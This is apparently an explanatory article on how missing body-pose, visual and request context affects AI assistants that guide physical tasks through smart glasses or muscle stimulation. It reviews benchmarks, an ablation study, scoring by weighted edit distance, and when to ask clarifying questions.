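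Pose can also determine which limb should move. The cyclist who asked for help with her cleat didn't say which shoe was stuck. Ho and colleagues say the photograph and her pose showed that it was the right shoe. A photograph taken from head height may show little more than the handlebar, in which case the position of her legs would be the main clue. A model with neither clue might well choose the right foot anyway, but only by luck.

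### Putting a pose into words

The motion-capture suit in Ho and colleagues' system contains inertial sensors, which detect how each limb turns and accelerates. The system combines these measurements with hand positions from the glasses' camera in a digital skeleton. Rules then turn the pose into phrases such as "palm up" by describing each limb's direction along three axes that follow the wearer's view.

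The phrases make the pose readable for a language model, but they discard detail. How much they discard depends on where the rules draw the line between one phrase and the next. Sayem, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *HandVQA*, a test of how well models understand hands, published the boundaries they used for finger joints, where 180 degrees is completely straight:

| Angle at the joint | Phrase |
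|---|---|
| Under 105 degrees | "bent completely inward" |
| 105 to just under 150 degrees | "bent inward" |
| 150 to just under 170 degrees | "bent slightly inward" |
| 170 degrees or more | "straight" |

Joints at 106 and 149 degrees get the same phrase, while joints at 149 and 151 degrees get different ones. A model that receives only "bent inward" can't distinguish a finger nearly closed around a handle from one that is still far from closed. Ho and colleagues' rules may use different cutoffs, but any short list of phrases has this problem. A phrase like "palm up" also leaves out whether the hand is moving, what it is touching and how much weight it is carrying.

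In Ho and colleagues' system, this loss affects the planning more than the final check. The language model chooses movements from the words alone, but the rules that enforce joint limits use the tracked pose.

Pose data can also go missing. The suit keeps measuring an arm that has left the camera's view, but the hand tracker only works when the hand is in view, so the model loses the finger positions and the image of the fingers at the same time. The data can also go out of date if the wearer lowers her arm while the model is generating the instructions. Ho and colleagues avoided both problems in their ablation study by setting the digital skeleton to the right pose for each task. The study therefore measured the value of accurate pose data, and a suit that has slipped on the wearer's arm would probably help less.

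### Reading the body from first-person video

Smart glasses aren't normally paired with motion capture, so the model usually has to infer the wearer's pose from the video. *SOMA* (Tashkovska, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) tests how well 37 models do this, using 1,632 multiple-choice questions about first-person clips of everyday activities. The clips average 36 seconds. The questions cover, for example, which hand performed an action, the wearer's posture, and whether the wearer pushed or pulled something. Each has four options, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

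Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote most of the questions from existing descriptions of the wearers' movements. Four models tried to answer them without the video, and the researchers discarded every question that at least two models got right. This removed 45.9 per cent of all questions, 53.7 per cent of those about which hand was used and 62.4 per cent of those about posture. Random guessing would have removed only about 26 per cent. Default assumptions about the body are therefore often correct, and the remaining questions are disproportionately those where they fail. The scores probably understate how often the same models would be right about ordinary footage.

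Five people each answered all the questions, taking an average of 93 hours, and got 68.5 per cent right. The best model, Qwen3.6-27B, got 50.0 per cent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 47.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 44.8 per cent. The newer Qwen3.8-27B also got 47.0 per cent, or 50.9 per cent with a prompt to reason step by step. Three models trained on first-person video did no better than general models of a similar size. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the gap between models and people may now be smaller.

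The size of the gap varies with the type of question. The best model is not the same one in every row:

| What the question asks | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Which hand performed the action | 90.5% | 74.6% |
| Which of two opposite movements it was, such as push or pull | 86.1% | 71.4% |
| How the two hands worked together | 78.3% | 53.0% |
| Which way the wearer moved or turned | 66.3% | 46.4% |
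| What posture the wearer was in | 61.9% | 53.0% |
| What one body part was doing while another was busy | 50.3% | 51.4% |

### Limbs outside the picture and limbs in plain view

In the last row, people did no better than the best model. These questions might ask what the wearer's legs were doing while the hands folded clothes, and the relevant body part is often outside the frame. People and models then have to infer the answer from indirect clues, such as how the camera moves. These clues help, since both scores are about twice what guessing would give. But people with unlimited time still got half the answers wrong, so much of the information is probably missing from the video, which limits how much a better model could improve without another sensor.

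The comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are, because the highest of 37 scores probably includes some luck. Most of the models scored between 28 and 48 per cent on these questions. The luck doesn't affect the conclusion about missing information, which is based on the people's score.

People correctly answered nine out of ten questions about which hand performed an action, so the evidence was nearly always in the video. The best model still got a quarter of these questions wrong, which suggests that it misread the video rather than lacked the information.

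People watched the whole clip, while each model received only 16 frames and could not see what happened between them. Tashkovska and colleagues tested whether this mattered by giving nine models between one and 64 frames. Average accuracy rose by 5.4 points from one frame to 16, but by at most another 0.5 points after that, so a shortage of frames explains little of the overall gap.

Gaps between frames may explain more of the errors in counting. People counted repeated movements correctly 88.9 per cent of the time, and the best model 43.6 per cent. Of the 37 models, 24 undercounted more often than they overcounted, as expected if some repetitions fell between frames. An assistant that undercounts might tell someone to turn a screw three more times when it is already tight.

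The researchers also looked for the causes of errors in the models' written reasoning. They took 200 questions that both Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B got wrong and had two other models sort the errors into four types. On questions about the body's position and movement, the most common error was misperceiving what the wearer's body was doing. In one clip, the wearer throws clothes onto a sofa, but Gemma-4-31B described the movement as lifting them off.

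Answers based on expectation were less common. In one, Qwen3.8-27B noted that both hands were active but disregarded this because it expected the answer to be the hand handling the object. The sorting may have counted other such answers as misperceptions, because a model that assumes the usual movement can describe it in its written reasoning as if it had seen it, just as models given no image described details of one.

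Extended reasoning didn't reliably help. Tashkovska and colleagues tested it on 12 models, and five improved by at least one point, all from the Qwen family. On questions about body position, most models stayed about the same or got worse. Reasoning can help a model compare observations but can't correct one that was wrong from the start.

### The bias towards the right hand

Ho and colleagues used a hand tracker to avoid right-handed defaults but didn't measure the bias. Tashkovska and colleagues measured it in 37 models. Average accuracy was 78.8 per cent when the correct answer was the right hand and 44.3 per cent when it was the left. People scored 89.8 and 92.7 per cent respectively, so the left-hand clips were no harder to read.

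All but two of the models did better on the right hand. Their accuracy on the left ranged from 9.2 to 80.6 per cent, and the gap between hands tended to be smaller in the strongest models. A model that always answered "right" would score 100 per cent on the right hand and zero on the left. The average model therefore makes some use of the video, but it seems to default to "right" when the evidence is weak.

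Tashkovska and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from training data, since about 90 per cent of people are right-handed. As in the bottle-cap example, if a model starts with a 90 per cent expectation of a right hand, "left" becomes the better answer only when the evidence is more than nine times as likely with a left hand as with a right. A clear view of a thumb might be strong enough evidence, but a blurred hand at the edge of the frame probably isn't.

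The bias also appears with robots. *ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used images from the viewpoint of a simulated two-armed household robot. In one task, the model received a starting image and an ordered list of changes, such as the right hand grasping a drill, and had to put a shuffled set of later images in the matching order. The researchers then compared the changes implied by the model's order with the real ones.

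GPT-5 mini mistook 9.38 per cent of the left-hand changes for right-hand ones and 4.67 per cent of the right-hand changes for left-hand ones. Both error rates are low, but the first is about twice the second. The two studies used different tasks and different bodies, so their agreement is better evidence of a general bias than either result alone. However, GPT-5 mini is now an old model, and these figures are weak evidence of how large the bias is in its successors.

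This also affects right-handed people. Someone holding a torch in her right hand has to open a fuse box with her left, and an assistant that mixes up her hands may tell her to put the torch down or to use the hand that is holding it.

A wider lens would keep both hands in view more often, but it may make the image harder for a model to interpret. Wang and colleagues also varied the robot's camera and found that GPT-5 mini was significantly less accurate at putting images in order with wider fields of view, including a fisheye lens. Raising the camera to half a metre above normal eye level also lowered its accuracy on this task. The researchers attribute this to training on pictures that resemble what people normally see. Changing the robot's colour, even to a human skin tone, made no significant difference.

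### Finger angles

For tasks that depend on the fingers, such as squeezing the sides of a child-resistant cap, a model needs to know how the fingers are positioned as well as which hand is free. Sayem and colleagues generated more than 1.6 million multiple-choice questions from three collections of hand images with measured joint positions. The model sees an image and must pick the sentence that correctly describes how far a joint is bent, how far apart two joints are, or where one joint is relative to another.

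They tested three models with 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA Mistral, DeepSeek Janus Pro and Qwen2.5-VL. On finger angles, with the four phrases from the table above as options, the models scored 34 to 42 per cent on two of the collections. On the third, whose first-person images are the most like the view from smart glasses, they scored 23 to 26 per cent, about the same as random guessing.

All three models usually chose "bent slightly inward", regardless of the finger's actual pose. That is a plausible default for a relaxed hand, but least useful when the exact bend matters. Qwen2.5-VL had a similar default for distance, answering that two joints were "close" in 93 per cent of the cases where they were moderately far apart. When a question asked whether one joint was to the left or right of another, all the models scored close to 50 per cent, again about the same as guessing.

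Further training on these questions greatly raised accuracy on the first-person images, to between 63 and 68 per cent for finger angles and between 90 and 94 per cent for left and right. The pictures therefore contained much more information than the models had used before this training, so most of the original errors were misreadings. Finger angles remained the hardest type of question. Sayem and colleagues suggest that this is because their training left the part of the model that processes images unchanged.

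The training also improved performance on tasks the models hadn't practised. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy rose from 71.9 to 82.2 per cent in recognising hand gestures, and from 80.3 to 82.9 per cent in recognising how hands interact with objects in video. These are small models, well behind the best available ones, so their scores before training are a poor guide to what current assistants can see. The benefit of training on measured hand positions is more likely to hold as models improve.

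### Adding body motion to the video

Better training on pictures can't recover everything about a limb outside the picture, so one option is to give the model motion data directly. Tashkovska and colleagues did this with two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B. They assembled 28,596 training questions with 110 hours of matching video and body motion. A separate program converted the motion into lists of numbers, which the language model received alongside those from the video. This avoids reducing a pose to a phrase such as "palm up".

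Most of the improvement came from the additional training on video. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the test from 35.4 to 41.5 per cent and InternVL3.5-8B's from 35.2 to 41.4 per cent. Adding motion brought less than one further point for each model, but the average conceals larger changes in opposite directions:

| Model and type of question | Trained on video | Trained on video and motion |
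|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, all questions | 41.5% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, posture | 46.4% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, which hand | 57.9% | 53.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, all questions | 41.4% | 41.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, posture | 47.3% | 50.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, which hand | 58.5% | 52.5% |

Motion data made the models better at identifying posture, which a head-mounted camera shows poorly, and worse at identifying the hand, which the camera usually shows well. The test averages 136 questions per type, so a three-point difference is about four questions. But the same pattern appeared in a second experiment, where the researchers withheld motion data from the models trained on both camera and motion data. Posture accuracy fell by 10.9 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and 16.4 points for InternVL3.5-8B, while hand accuracy rose by 3.3 and 9.8 points.

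Tashkovska and colleagues think that motion data may distract a model when the evidence is already visible. If so, an assistant should rely more on the camera for a hand in view and more on body sensors for legs or an arm outside the frame.

When trained on motion without video, the two models scored 28.2 and 29.5 per cent, only slightly better than guessing. The same forearm rotation can turn a key or a jar lid, so pose can supplement a view of the scene but can't replace it.

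It's unclear from these results how much pose would help a system like Ho and colleagues'. The questions are about what the wearer did, but an assistant has to decide what the wearer should do next, starting from the current pose. A model that can't extract much from a stream of motion data might still make good use of a plain statement that the left hand is empty and the right hand is on the club.

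### Sensors that watch from outside

Some models can estimate a person's pose without an ordinary camera. *OmniSenMo* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents a language model that accepts input from any combination of five sensors: an ordinary camera, a depth camera, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), millimetre-wave radar and WiFi signals. The sensors are elsewhere in the room rather than on the person, so the system is closer to a kitchen fitted with sensors than to a pair of smart glasses.

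Such sensors are difficult to combine because an image and a radio signal have little in common. Guo and colleagues therefore convert each sensor's data into the same form, with one set of numbers for each of 17 points on the body in every frame. The language model can then compare, for example, the radar and depth camera data for the left wrist. Because recordings with all five sensors are scarce, the researchers first trained the model on simulated sensor data made from existing motion-capture recordings.

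The system also handles gaps differently from a model whose prompt omits a line. A learned placeholder marks each missing sensor, and the model estimates that sensor's contribution from the other sensors' measurements of the same person. It learned to do this during training, when the researchers hid some of the sensors at random.

OmniSenMo placed the body's joints with an average error of 84.1 millimetres on actions absent from its real training data, compared with 89.0 for LEO-Fuse, an earlier system. It recognised 69.2 per cent of these actions, compared with 42.8 per cent for another system, HoloLLM. It beat both even without the ordinary camera that they used. Other sensors can therefore recover a good deal of what a camera misses, at least for whole-body movements such as raising an arm or bending a knee.

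They recover much less of what a wearer needs for turning a handle. An error of 84 millimetres is about the width of an adult's palm, and 17 points for the whole body are fewer than the 21 HandVQA uses for a single hand. The positions of an elbow and a wrist also don't show which way the palm is facing. In Ho and colleagues' example, the missing instruction was to turn the forearm, which can leave the elbow and wrist where they are.

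## Measuring the effect of each missing input

The two sets of instructions for the spray can show that a missing input can change an instruction, but a single comparison like this can't show how much the input usually matters. Ho and colleagues measured this in an ablation study. Their muscle-stimulation system, running GPT-4.1, generated instructions for 12 tasks, first with all its parts and then with one part removed. The researchers scored each result against an expert's list.

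### Twelve tasks and five versions of the system

The tasks fall into three groups of four. The number after each task is how many movements the expert's list contains.

| Group | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Context tasks | Spraying paint (3), spraying cooking oil (1), taking a picture with a disposable camera (4), picking up nails with a magnetic sweeper (8) |
| Pose tasks | Unclipping the right shoe from a bicycle pedal (2), opening a push-and-turn pill bottle (9), using a mitre saw with the body out of view (17), placing the left hand on a golf club (7) |
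| Body-limit tasks | Opening a tilt-turn window (9), removing an avocado's stone left-handed (14), cutting vegetables left-handed (17), opening a bucket of paint (1) |

Three of the researchers, with a combined 23 years of EMS experience, wrote the lists before the evaluation. They aimed for the smallest set of movements that would show a person how to do each task, and checked the commands by stimulating their own muscles. The work took about 20 hours.

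They then compared five versions of the system:

- The full system had every part except the checkpoints, because each task came with only a starting photograph.
- The "no context" version lost the photograph, the object labels and the location, and received "help me" in place of the real request.
- The "no pose" version lost the position of the user's body.
- The "no body knowledge" version kept the list of movements that stimulation can produce, but lost the joint limits, the rules linking neighbouring joints, and preferences such as the user's dominant hand.
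- The plain model was a single call to GPT-4.1 with the request "help me". It also received the output format and the list of valid movements, since otherwise nobody could have compared its answers with the rest.

Each version wrote one list per task, which makes 60 lists in total.

### How the weighted edit distance works

The score is a weighted edit distance, the lowest total cost of the changes that turn the generated list into the expert's. A perfect match scores zero. The costs are:

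| Error in the generated list | Cost |
|---|---|
| An extra instruction (an "insertion") | 1 |
| A missing instruction (a "deletion") | 6 |
| Wrong side of the body | 2 |
| Wrong joint | 2 |
| Wrong direction, such as bending instead of straightening | 1 |
| An angle beyond the joint limit | 2 |
| Wrong format, such as a range of angles instead of one | 2 |

Ho and colleagues chose a small penalty for extra instructions because an extra movement may only embellish the right one. The penalty for a missing movement is much larger because the omission probably leaves the task unfinished. If one instruction has several faults, their penalties are added together.

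Suppose the expert's list is to close the right fingers, turn the right wrist and bend the right elbow. The system's list is to close the right fingers, turn the left wrist, bend the right elbow and raise the right shoulder. The wrong side adds 2 penalty points and the extra movement adds 1, for a total of 3. If the system had stopped after the left wrist, the total would be 8, because the missing elbow movement adds 6. The two lists often differ in length, so software tries different ways of lining them up and uses the one with the lowest total.

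None of these penalties applies to an angle that is possible but wrong, so "right elbow, flexion, 30 degrees" and "right elbow, flexion, 90 degrees" count as the same instruction. This omission matters for pose because a system that assumes the wrong starting position may well choose the right joint and direction but the wrong amount of movement. The study can't detect that error unless the angle exceeds a joint limit, so it may understate the effect of missing pose context.

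### The results

These are the average distances, where lower is better:

| Version | All 12 tasks | Context tasks | Pose tasks | Body-limit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 15.4 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| No pose | 24.6 | 11.3 | 35.0 | 27.5 |
| No context | 28.4 | 23.8 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| No body knowledge | 30.8 | 11.0 | 39.8 | 41.3 |
| Plain model | 45.6 | 25.3 | 49.8 | 61.8 |

The full system came closest to the expert in every group. Removing the context increased the distance to the expert most on the context tasks, from 6.8 to 23.8. Removing the pose increased the distance on the pose tasks from 19.3 to 35.0.

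Removing the body knowledge lowered scores on the pose tasks even more than removing the pose. Ho and colleagues attribute part of this to the penalties for impossible angles and bad format. Without those penalties, the no-pose version would have scored the lowest of the three. The angle penalty also favours the full system by design, because that system's rules stop or adjust impossible movements before scoring. Only the two versions without those rules could incur the penalty, and both did.

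### The disposable camera

On a disposable film camera, the user has to advance the film before taking the next picture. The no-context version's instructions covered only pressing the shutter, which is the right default for most cameras today. The instructions from all the other versions included advancing the film first.

Surprisingly, the no-context version pressed a shutter even though it had no photograph, no object label and no request beyond "help me". It still had the pose of the hands, which may have resembled the pose of someone holding a camera. Or it may just have bent the index finger, a common movement that happens to press the shutter in this task.

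The plain model also received only "help me", but it had the photograph and advanced the film. This suggests that the picture probably mattered more in this task than the wording of the request.

### The golf club

The golf task gives the opposite result. The no-pose version had the photograph but gave no instruction, because it treated both hands as already on the club. The no-context version had neither the photograph nor the real request but still moved the left hand, so the pose alone may have been enough of a clue.

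This one answer weighs heavily on the averages. The expert's list has seven movements, and the published penalty is 6 for each missing movement, so an empty answer receives 7 × 6 = 42. Giving the same seven movements for the wrong hand would have received a penalty of 2 for each, or 7 × 2 = 14.

A different kind of mistake in one output would have reversed the order of the no-pose and no-context versions on the pose tasks. The no-pose version averaged 35.0 over the four tasks, a total of 140 points, and 42 of those came from the golf club task. With the wrong-hand answer there instead, its average would have been 28.0, better than the no-context version's 30.8.

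### Whether a wrong movement should cost less than silence

A movement on the wrong side, at the wrong joint and in the wrong direction adds at most 5 to the distance, as long as the angle is possible and the format is correct. A missing movement adds 6. A system therefore scores better by giving any valid movement than by giving none, so tuning a model to lower this distance would teach it to guess, much as exam-style grading does.

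This scoring can be defended because the system is meant to show people how to do something, and they can learn from a movement that is partly wrong. In the user study by Ho and colleagues, the researchers planted errors in the instructions. One participant felt the shaking movement for a spray can in his left hand and copied it with his right, which he could not have done if the system had given an empty answer.

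But the same study suggests that wrong-hand errors can be hard to recover from. In the spray-can task, the system shook the left hand while the right hand held the can. Five of the 12 participants never reported understanding that the can needed shaking, so the researchers counted those trials as failures. The other four tasks with planted errors had one failure in 48 trials. The comparison is imperfect because a person can paint without shaking the can and may not notice the mistake, but would easily see that a pill bottle was still closed.

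The penalty for a wrong movement should also depend on its possible consequences. For the mitre saw, an answer with no instructions gets a penalty of 17 × 6 = 102, while an answer that gives all 17 movements for the wrong side gets 34. Scoring the wrong-side answer as three times better would be hard to defend, because giving no instructions leaves the user's hands where they are, while the wrong-side instructions could move a hand that was resting near the blade.

 

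### What the scores mean on their own

GuideMe's overall score rewards a system that never speaks, so the table below also shows what some simple answers would score here. The first and last rows are calculated from the published costs and the lengths of the expert's lists.

| Answer | All 12 tasks | Context tasks | Pose tasks | Body-limit tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's list with left and right swapped | 15.3 | 8.0 | 17.5 | 20.5 |
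| Full system | 15.4 | 6.8 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Plain model | 45.6 | 25.3 | 49.8 | 61.8 |
| No instructions at all | 46.0 | 24.0 | 52.5 | 61.5 |

The plain model scored almost exactly what it would have scored by giving no instructions. The full system scored about the same as an expert who confuses left and right in every instruction. Its instructions may have been better than that score suggests, since many of its errors may have been harmless extra movements, counted at one point each. The distance doesn't distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones, so it works better for comparing versions than for judging whether any of them is good enough to use.

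### How far the ranking depends on the weights

Ho and colleagues also published unweighted distances, which count every change as one. The overall distances fall in the same order as the weighted ones: 10 for the full system, 11 without pose, 12 without context, 13 without body knowledge and 19 for the plain model. But the gaps are much smaller. The plain model is about twice as far from the expert as the full system, compared with three times as far on the weighted measure.

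The order changes on the pose tasks, where the full system scores 11 and the versions without pose and without context both score 9. By this measure, removing pose improved the instructions, probably because the full system made more errors that carry a low penalty, while the no-pose version left movements out.

The unweighted distance isn't a fair measure either. Lower is better, and an empty answer would score 7.7 while the full system scores 10, so the measure is no use for ranking assistants. Missing movements need a larger penalty than extra ones, but how much larger is still an open question.

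The full system scores better than an empty answer whenever the penalty for a missing movement, w, is above about 2 points. An empty answer's average distance is 7.67 × w. The full system's is 15.4 when w is 6, and lowering w can't raise it. The claim that pose data improve the pose tasks is less secure, because it depends on the penalties chosen. The researchers have released the generated lists along with the expert's, so anyone can recalculate the distances with other penalties.

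### Several changes at once

The no-context version lost four inputs at once, so its average shows that they matter as a group, but not which matters most. The most important input probably differs by task. The photograph seems to have been decisive for the camera, while the request would matter more for the cyclist, because her handlebar gives little information about her shoe.

The version without body knowledge has a similar problem. It lost both the joint limits, which are a check on the output, and the user's preferred hand, which is context. Two of the four body-limit tasks were left-handed, so some of the decline on those tasks may have come from defaulting to the right hand.

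The plain model differed from the full system in even more ways. It made one call instead of three, had no joint limits and received "help me" instead of the real request. Some of the gap between 45.6 and 15.4 must therefore come from the vaguer request rather than the system's design. A plain model with the full request would have been a fairer baseline.

### More than one right answer

The people who built the system also wrote the reference lists. They wrote the lists before the evaluation, so they could not adjust them to suit the results, but they may still have favoured the kinds of movement their system tends to produce. Repeating the evaluation with lists from outside experts would show whether they did.

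A bigger difficulty, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, is that different movements can achieve the same result. One participant in their user study said he normally turns a bottle cap with his wrist, but the system used his elbow and the cap still came off. If the expert lists the elbow and the system uses the wrist, the distance increases by 2 points even though the movement works, which is the same penalty as for turning the wrong hand.

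*OmniAssistBench* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a test of video assistants, handles tasks with several valid routes by telling the model which one to follow. For a latte, for example, the prompt puts the espresso before the milk, although either order works. This makes scoring fairer but gives the model part of the answer, so it would suit a test of missing context only if the prescribed route didn't reveal the missing fact. For muscle stimulation, it would be better to accept several reference lists, or to check whether the movements open the bottle.

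### Removing one input or supplying only one

The study by Ho and colleagues removes one part and keeps the rest. The opposite design supplies one input and nothing else. The two can give very different results, as two invented cases show:

| Inputs the model receives | Lid reads "push down", and the user says "it's a push-down cap" | User says "turn the valve I'm not holding", and sensors show which valve the hand is on |
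|---|---|---|
| Both | Right | Right |
| Only the first | Right | Wrong |
| Only the second | Right | Wrong |
| Neither | Wrong | Wrong |

When either of two inputs is enough, removing one changes nothing, so an all-except-one test would suggest that neither matters. An only-one test would suggest that neither helps if the model needs both.

Qorbani, Paynabar and Moghaddam (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide*, used both designs. They took 625 questions from HoloAssist, a Microsoft collection of recordings in which people wearing augmented-reality headsets do practical tasks, such as making coffee or changing a circuit breaker, while a human instructor guides them. GPT-4o answered each question in the instructor's place. It could receive four kinds of context:

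- the usual duration of the task
- the usual steps
- the step the person was on
- the person's hand actions so far, as short phrases such as "grab screw"

When the researchers removed one input at a time, the answers were worst without the hand actions. Removing the usual steps or the current step hurt the answers less, and by about the same amount. When the researchers supplied only one input, the current step and the hand actions produced the best answers, both with median scores of around 4 out of 5. The current step had a slightly higher median, but the hand actions led to fewer very poor answers.

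The current step was one of the most useful inputs on its own, but removing it reduced performance only moderately. This may be because hand actions provide some of the same information. Someone who has just grabbed a screw and picked up a screwdriver, for example, is probably on the step that involves screws. An assistant that can detect hand actions may therefore lose little if its step tracker fails.

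These results don't show that pose matters more than vision. A phrase like "grab screw" names an object as well as a movement, so it includes information about the scene that a motion-capture suit couldn't supply. GPT-4o also received no images. All the context was text based on labels from human annotators, and a real system that had to recognise the actions from video would make mistakes. The researchers never removed the earlier conversation, so its value is unknown.

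### A language model as the judge

Both of these comparisons relied on a language model to score the answers. Qorbani and colleagues checked their judge against people in a related experiment, where they added the four kinds of context one after another. The scores are out of 5:

| Scored by | Duration only | All four kinds of context | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 2.69 | 4.41 | 1.72 |
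| People | 3.48 | 4.39 | 0.91 |

Both evaluations showed that more context helped, and they agreed on the best answer 83.7 per cent of the time. But the improvement was nearly twice as large in the language model's scores, mainly because it gave lower scores to answers written with little context.

The judge's instructions may explain the difference. An answer could get full marks for relevance if it was "fully grounded in the provided context/hand actions". The judge received the hand actions even when GPT-4o didn't, so a sensible general answer would lose marks for not mentioning them. The fullest prompt also included an instruction to pay close attention to the hand actions, which would have steered GPT-4o towards what the judge rewarded. The finding that hand actions matter most is based only on this judge's scores, because people didn't score the all-except-one or only-one answers.

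Using several judges doesn't remove this kind of bias. Qorbani and colleagues got the same upward trend from GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, but all three followed the same instructions. Automatic measures of similarity to the human instructor's replies showed no improvement, and one fell from 0.54 to 0.51. These measures often give low scores to good answers that are worded differently, so the human ratings are the best evidence that the context helped.

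When Sun and colleagues removed the video from a task in which the assistant had to give advice suited to the user's surroundings, Gemini 3 Pro's score went up. With video, the model tended to answer in a list of timestamps and cues, which the scoring rules penalised as unlike speech, whereas it answered conversationally without video. The rise came from the style of the answers and doesn't show whether the advice was right. GPT-5 was the judge, and two other judges largely agreed with its scores across the test.

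The edit distance avoids this problem because a program calculates it and the wording of an answer has no effect. However, it accepts only one list of movements as correct.

### Changing one input where it changes the answer

Removing an input is informative only if the right answer depends on it. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that robot-control models kept most of their performance without their language instructions in scenes where the objects on the table already implied the usual task. The instructions matter a great deal when someone wants the robot to do something else in the same scene, so this result doesn't show that they are unimportant.

 

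In *OmniGUI*, a test of models that operate smartphones, Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026) first sorted the tasks by whether any step depended on video or sound. Annotators judged whether a still screenshot was enough to determine the next action before they saw the video and heard the sound. When the researchers then removed the video and sound, Gemini 3 Pro's share of exactly correct actions fell from 57.9 to 48.9 per cent on tasks where some step depended on them, but only from 69.0 to 68.9 per cent on tasks where the screenshot was enough. An average over all the tasks would have obscured this difference. WAGIBench similarly compared inputs only on recordings where the extra input mattered.

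The second group is useful as a control. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9 points higher there when the researchers removed the video and sound, so irrelevant input had been lowering its score. Without that group, they could have mistaken this distraction for evidence that the model didn't need video.

For a wearable assistant, the clearest test would use matched pairs in which one input changes and the right instruction changes with it. These are invented examples:

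| Input that changes | What stays the same | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | "Help me spray this" | Paint can by a fence: shake it first | Oil can by a pan: don't shake it |
| Location | Close-up of a handle, "open this for ventilation" | Tilt-turn window in Germany: handle straight up, then pull | Casement in Britain: handle sideways, then push |
| Request | Tilt-turn window in Germany | "For ventilation": handle straight up | "So I can clean the outside": handle sideways |
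| Pose | A bar in view, hands below the frame | Palm down: reach and grip | Palm up: turn the forearm over first |

The researchers would test the model on both versions of the task, first with the input and then without it. Without the input, the two prompts are identical but the correct instructions differ, so the model can't reliably get both right. If it gives the same instruction each time, that instruction reflects its default assumption. When the researchers remove the photograph, they would also have to remove the object labels, which come from the photograph and would reveal what it showed.

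Pairs like these can also show whether a model uses an input it does receive. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 197 pairs of pictures, each with a normal picture and an edited one that changed the right answer to a counting question, such as how many legs an animal has. The small model Qwen-3B answered 138 of the normal pictures correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, it gave the same answer after the edit. A test with only normal pictures would have made the model look fairly good at counting.

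It helps to record which wrong answer the model gives. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), another test with altered images, counts answers that follow the usual case separately from other errors. For the oil can, "shake it" would count as a default assumption and "turn the cap" as another error. A third category should cover answers that ask a question or say that something is missing. The edit distance would score these answers as failures.

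Researchers can also replace an input with a false one. *Whole-Body Motion Guided Reference Generation for Uncertainty-Aware Compliant Assistance* (2026) does this for an exoskeleton, a motorised frame that assists the wearer's movements. It keeps the physical measurements the same and swaps the task description for one that doesn't match. Removing the location shows what the model defaults to without it, while giving a false location shows how far the model follows it over the photograph.

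### Repeating each run

In the study by Ho and colleagues, the average for each group of tasks rests on four outputs. They report that the full system had the lowest distance "for all 12 tasks". If they mean it was lowest on each task, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a given version would beat an equally good one on all 12 only once in 4,096 tries. But if they mean the average across the tasks, a few unusual outputs could have made a large difference, as the golf club example shows.

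Suppose a model gives the right instruction 70 per cent of the time with the pose and 40 per cent without it. With one run of each, there is a 42 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6) that the model succeeds with the pose and fails without it, a 12 per cent chance of the reverse, and a 46 per cent chance that both runs give the same result. With 20 runs of each, the measured difference would usually fall within about 15 points of the true 30-point difference, and with 50 runs within about 10. Repeated runs only average out the variation in the model's replies, so the test would also need more tasks before its results could apply to tasks in general.

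Measuring the effect of removing each input would take about eight hours. The test would compare the full system with four versions that each lack one input: the photograph, request, location or pose. Running all five versions 20 times on each of 12 tasks gives 1,200 runs, at the system's average of 23.6 seconds per run. Testing all 16 combinations of the four inputs would take about 25 hours and would also show which inputs overlap and which help only when used together.

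The code is public, so the same test could compare GPT-4.1 with a current model. A newer model might detect from the photograph that the golfer's left hand is free, so removing the pose would worsen its instructions less. It might also rely more on default assumptions, and only a test with matched pairs would distinguish these effects.

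## Supplying the missing context or asking for it

An assistant that can't tell how a bottle cap works doesn't have to guess. Suppose, as before, that the wearer's fingers cover the lid. The assistant has several options:

| Option | What the assistant does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Read more data | Looks for an earlier frame that shows the lid | There may be no such frame |
| Request another view | "Lift your fingers so I can see the lid" | The wearer has to stop and move |
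| Ask a question | "Is there any writing on the lid?" | The wearer may not know, or may be mistaken |
| Give a branched instruction | "Twist the cap. If it spins freely, press down as you twist" | The first attempt has to be harmless |
| Decline | "I can't tell how this cap opens" | The bottle stays closed |

The best way to get missing information depends partly on who or what has it. A wearer can read the text on a lid, and only she can say that her knee is sore, but she can't give the angle of her forearm in degrees, which a motion sensor can.

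Branched instructions suit spoken guidance because the wearer can feel whether the cap is spinning freely. A muscle stimulator can't rely on her to choose the branch in the same way, so it has to stop after the first twist and check the result before selecting the next movement.

### When a question is worth the interruption

An assistant should ask when the expected loss that the answer would avoid is greater than the cost of the interruption. Let p(c) be the probability of case c, and L(a, c) the loss from giving instruction a in that case. If the answer would settle which case holds, then

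loss avoided = min_a Σ p(c) × L(a, c) − Σ p(c) × min_a L(a, c)

The first term is the expected loss from the best instruction the assistant can give now. The second term is the expected loss if the assistant could learn the case before choosing. When every wrong instruction has the same loss L and a right one has none, the rule simplifies to asking when the chance of being wrong is greater than k / L, where k is the loss from asking.

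The earlier bottle example used invented frequencies of 80 per cent twist caps, 15 per cent push-and-twist and 5 per cent squeeze-and-twist. We can compare the options by how much of the wearer's time they take. A wrong instruction wastes 30 seconds and a question takes 8. The branched instruction takes 2 seconds longer to hear, wastes 5 seconds on a failed first twist if the cap is push-and-twist, and doesn't help with a squeeze-and-twist cap.

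| What the assistant says | Expected cost in seconds |
|---|---|
| "Twist the cap" | 0.20 × 30 = 6 |
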